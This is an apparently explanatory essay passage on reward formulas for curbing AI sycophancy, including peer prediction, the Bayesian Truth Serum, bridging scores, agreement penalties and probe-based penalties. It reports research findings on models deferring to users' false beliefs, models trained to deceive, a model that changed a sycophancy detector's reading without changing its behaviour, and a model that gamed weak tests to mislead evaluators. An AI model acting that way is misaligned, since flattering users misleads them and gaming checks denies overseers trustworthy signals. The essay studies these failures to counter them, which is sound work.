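None of these methods can correct an error in the evidence. If the medical literature on moderate drinking is misleading, experts will read the misleading studies, an AI will quote them, and the better debater may win by citing them. Hindsight won't reveal the mistake either, because one drinker's health is almost no evidence of an average effect. When someone asks whether to forgive their brother, raters can check the facts in an answer, but there may be no right answer to check the advice against.

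## Scoring rules and rewards that do not pay for agreement

A company can also keep the same raters and change the formula that turns their judgments into a score. Some formulas give higher scores to answers that are more common than people expected, which can let an informed minority outweigh a mistaken majority. Others subtract points when the AI agrees with a user's false belief, or replace people's judgments with a direct check of the answer.

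### Surprisingly popular answers

Suppose 65% of a crowd say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A majority vote gets this wrong, because the capital is Harrisburg. Under the surprisingly popular rule, each person also predicts what share of people will say yes. If the average prediction is 75%, "yes" gets fewer votes than expected (65% against 75%) and "no" gets more (35% against 25%), so the rule picks "no".

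The rule works here because the people who know the answer also know that others will get it wrong. People who vote yes mostly expect others to agree, and people who vote no also expect many yes votes because they know Philadelphia is the more famous city. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a high yes vote, but the informed people's no votes keep the actual yes vote below that prediction.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proves that with ideal respondents, the rule picks the answer best supported by the respondents' evidence. The paper also shows that asking people how confident they are isn't enough. Its counterexample uses simplified versions of the Philadelphia question and the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, so no formula that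 uses only those can get both right.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

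The predictions differ because of what respondents know about other people. In the Philadelphia example, they know that about 95% of people would say yes if it were the capital, and 67% if it weren't. For Columbia, those figures are 67% and 17%. Respondents don't know which case is real, so their predictions fall between the two figures. The actual vote then shows which case is real.

The researchers tested the rule on 490 items, counting a question again when a different group answered it. People answered questions about state capitals, general knowledge and the prices of artworks, and dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, so the rule had little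 scope to overturn the majority.

The artworks show how the rule can correct a shared bias. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, and each allows for this when pricing an unfamiliar work, so a vote counts the same knowledge many times. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

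The rule needs people to judge which answer is true. If they instead say which answer they like better and predict what others will like, it picks the answer that is more popular than they predicted, which may be no more accurate. The rule also can't help when nobody in the crowd knows the answer or when the available evidence is misleading. And someone who wants "yes" to win can manipulate it by voting yes and predicting that hardly anyone else will.

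### The Bayesian Truth Serum

To discourage such manipulation, Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people with a formula that Prelec published in 2004, the Bayesian Truth Serum. It is a form of peer prediction, a family of scoring rules that pay for informative reports by comparing them with other people's reports, without an answer key. A respondent r who gives answer k earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_{rj}}{\bar{x}_j}$$

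Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of people who gave answer j, $y_{rj}$ is the share that respondent r predicted, and $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction.

If everyone in the Philadelphia example predicts that 75% will say yes, people who say no score ln(0.35/0.25), or about 0.34 points, for their answer, and people who say yes score ln(0.65/0.75), or about −0.14. Everyone also loses about 0.02 points for predicting 75% instead of the actual 65%.

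The scoring rule rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes that Harrisburg is the capital will usually expect that answer to be more common than other people expect it to be. From that person's point of view, the honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. Prelec proved that in a large enough crowd, honesty gives the highest expected score if everyone else is honest.

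### Training a model with the serum

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score as a training reward. They wrote 1,000 true/false questions with ChatGPT's help, checked them, and added a user's opinion to each. A small model, SmolLM3-3B, answered each training question 64 times and predicted each time what percentage of people would say "true". These 64 responses served as the crowd. Training made higher-scoring responses more likely, without using the correct answers.

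The researchers then asked the model 100 new questions, with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the questions before training and on 4% afterwards. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the opinion was included and fell by two points when it was not.

They also trained versions with only part of the score, and one that was simply rewarded for correct answers.

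| Reward | Change in answers that flipped | Change in accuracy when the user gave an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | −19.0 points | +13 points |
| Surprise term only | +24.5 points | −29 points |
| Prediction term only | −13.6 points | +11 points |
| Correct answers | −18.0 points | +17 points |

The full score did nearly as well as an answer key. But in the third row, the prediction term produced most of the improvement by itself, even though it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this. They mention that the prompt may have discouraged deference on its own, since it told the model it would earn a reward for answers more common than expected.

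The result may not generalise. Of the four other small models that the researchers trained, only Phi-3 flipped noticeably less often, and they had used the correct answers to choose which version of it to keep. The other three flipped slightly more. All five models held their positions longer in a test with repeated pressure, though the change was statistically significant for only three. The researchers trained each model once per test. The method also used about 80 times as much computing power as two methods that train on correct answers, both of which reduced flips at least as much.

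### Predicting another model's answer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a form of peer prediction that works with long answers as well as yes or no. A small language model estimates how likely another participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading the answer to be scored. The score is

$$\ln P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \ln P(\text{other answer})$$

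If reading an answer raises the estimate from 10% to 40%, the answer earns ln 4, or about 1.39 points. If reading it lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the answer loses about 0.69 points. An informative answer should help predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. Llama recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the model that made the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well. Peer prediction had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that had not first learned to deceive, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can repair a damaged model than that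 it can improve an ordinary one.

The method did worst on the subjects where popular misconceptions are most likely. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.66 across scientific and technical subjects and 0.33 across other subjects. It was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

It could also fail when many participants were deceptive. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. The method held up better with a smaller predictor, and Qiu and colleagues think this is because a smaller model has less knowledge of its own and depends more on the participants' answers. The formula uses only the answers, so three participants who sincerely share a misconception could distort the scores in the same way as three who lie.

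### Honest reports of false beliefs

A rule that rewards honest reports can stop a model from abandoning its beliefs to please a user, but those beliefs may be false. If a model believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the Bayesian Truth Serum can reward it for saying so to a user who correctly doubts the claim. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve such an error. In their theory, a group that reversed every answer would earn the same score as an honest one. They expect training to avoid this only because the model starts out mostly honest.

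The surprisingly popular rule goes further by trying to identify the truth, but it works only if an informed minority expects the majority to be wrong. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of AI models contain such a minority. They asked five open models yes/no or true/false questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, and collected 25 answers per question from each model. They combined the answers by majority vote, by confidence and by the surprisingly popular rule, among other methods.

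No method reliably beat a single answer. For example, majority voting raised one model's accuracy on factual questions from 74% to 80%, but left a larger model at 80%. On questions about future events, every method did about as well as guessing. Each set had at most 100 questions, so the experiment could have missed small gains.

The surprisingly popular rule did especially badly on the expert-level questions, where the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. There were only 35 of these questions, and the models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the questions were misleading. The accuracy figures for individual models don't support the description in the paper's appendix of the rule's result on these questions as a large gain.

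Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failures to correlated errors. Even when they showed the models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also predicted other models' answers better than they predicted whether an answer was correct. Letting models exchange opinions may not help. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some groups of small models became confident in false claims after doing so.

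Agreement can be informative on other kinds of questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose from 12 candidate solutions to reasoning problems, and this beat the other selection methods that didn't use the answer key. The question format may explain part of the difference. Two models that both get a yes/no question wrong must give the same answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will seldom agree.

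### Training on predicted bridging scores

Community Notes displays only notes that people with opposing views find helpful, and the same signal could train an AI to write notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose this method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft. The system would calculate the note intercept from these predictions and use it as the reward.

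The paper doesn't test the proposal, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. The AI writer in the earlier field test was instructed to use varied sources, not trained with bridging scores. Tong and colleagues use the same name for their training on citations, which doesn't involve bridging.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or to make every note bland and inoffensive. Suppose an accurate note about a disputed ballot count gets an average rating of 0.9 from one side and 0.3 from the other, while a vaguer note that misses the main error gets 0.7 from both. With a global mean of 0.3 and no penalties, the accurate note's intercept is 0.30 and the vaguer note's is 0.40, so training favours the vaguer note. The researchers suggest rewarding novelty as well, which might make the notes less uniform but wouldn't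 make them more accurate.

Bridging also wouldn't necessarily make a chatbot less sycophantic. Suppose a company gives equal weight to people who hold the belief about knuckles and people who don't. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer the endorsement, as in the example of independent raters, the endorsement wins with 55% of the weighted vote. It wins even if believers are a small minority, because equal weighting gives them half the influence.

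### The smallest penalty for agreement

Engineers can instead keep the reward model and subtract points when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing agreement.

Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among those answers, and m₀ the average among the corrections. Subtracting λ points from every agreeing answer multiplies its weight in training by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the share of agreeing answers after training is

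$$\frac{p\,e^{-\beta\lambda}m_1}{p\,e^{-\beta\lambda}m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals the original share p when $e^{-\beta\lambda}m_1 = m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and λ is zero.

When every agreeing answer earns 0.5 points more than every correction, m₁ is $e^{0.5\beta}$ times m₀, so the penalty λ is 0.5 at any optimization pressure. In the knuckle example, this penalty keeps agreement with the myth at the base policy's rate of 30%. Without it, agreement would rise to 76% at β = 4. The penalty prevents that increase but doesn't correct the errors the base policy already makes.

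When rewards vary, subtracting the average gap isn't enough. In the earlier case, 5% of agreeing answers earned 3 points, the rest earned nothing, and corrections earned 1. Corrections therefore earned 0.85 points more on average. No penalty is needed at β = 1, but at β = 4 the formula gives a penalty of about 1.25 points.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. The single penalty keeps the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They didn't test either penalty by training a model.

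#### Detecting agreement

The penalty requires a detector that can identify both agreement and user errors. Suppose a user is right, 90% of the base policy's answers agree, and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. Mistakenly applying a 0.5-point penalty at β = 4 would cut agreement with this user to 55%. Agreement can also be hard to detect when an answer adopts the user's framing or leaves out an objection.

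In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) built a linear probe, a simple formula that detects signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, which made several open models less sycophantic under best-of-N sampling.

A model in training can learn to change the detector's reading without changing its behaviour. In a Stanford student project, *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro added a similar internal measure to the reward. Sycophancy fell sharply on that measure, but the model's deference to users, as rated by an AI judge, did not change significantly. The project covered only one base model and one task.

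*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) kept sycophancy from rising and preserved the benefits of preference training by penalising the model's reliance on an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. Few of the training examples looked sycophantic on their own, and neither filtering the data nor penalising individual answers helped. A newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy afterwards, so the training had not simply made it undetectable.

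### Rewards that check the answer

Verifiable rewards don't depend on whether anyone likes or believes an answer. Tong and colleagues note that training with answer keys, software tests and formal proof checkers has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. The version of SmolLM3 rewarded for correct answers also became much less sycophantic, although the reward didn't measure sycophancy.

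These rewards are only as good as the check. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model that wrote programs that misled evaluators was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which an incorrect program could also pass. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in this kind of reward as a mistake in how the checker was specified. Engineers can fix it by writing better tests, whereas a bias in preference data reflects what raters chose.

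For ordinary factual answers, a system can split the text into claims, search for sources and reward the claims that the sources support. The size of the penalty for unsupported claims then affects how much the model says. If each supported claim earns 1 point and each unsupported claim loses c points, a claim with probability p of being supported is worth including when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of c = 4, the threshold is 80%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. Suppose a model could tell a patient ten facts about a medicine and is correctly 95% sure of five and 85% sure of the others. With the smaller penalty, it includes all ten, and on average one is wrong. With the larger penalty, it includes only the first five and makes a quarter as many errors, but the patient misses about four true facts. A reward with no penalty for unsupported claims instead encourages the model to add as many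 claims as it can.

A search may also find many pages that repeat the belief about knuckles and none that confirm a true but obscure fact. If the checker occasionally accepts a false claim, strong training can make that kind of claim more common, just as it favours rare answers that a reward model scores too highly.

Checking claims one by one also misses what an answer leaves out, such as the risks of an investment fund. Someone has to judge whether the answer should have included those risks. If the company leaves that judgment to a customer who hoped for good news, an answer that omits them may get both a perfect accuracy score and the customer's approval.
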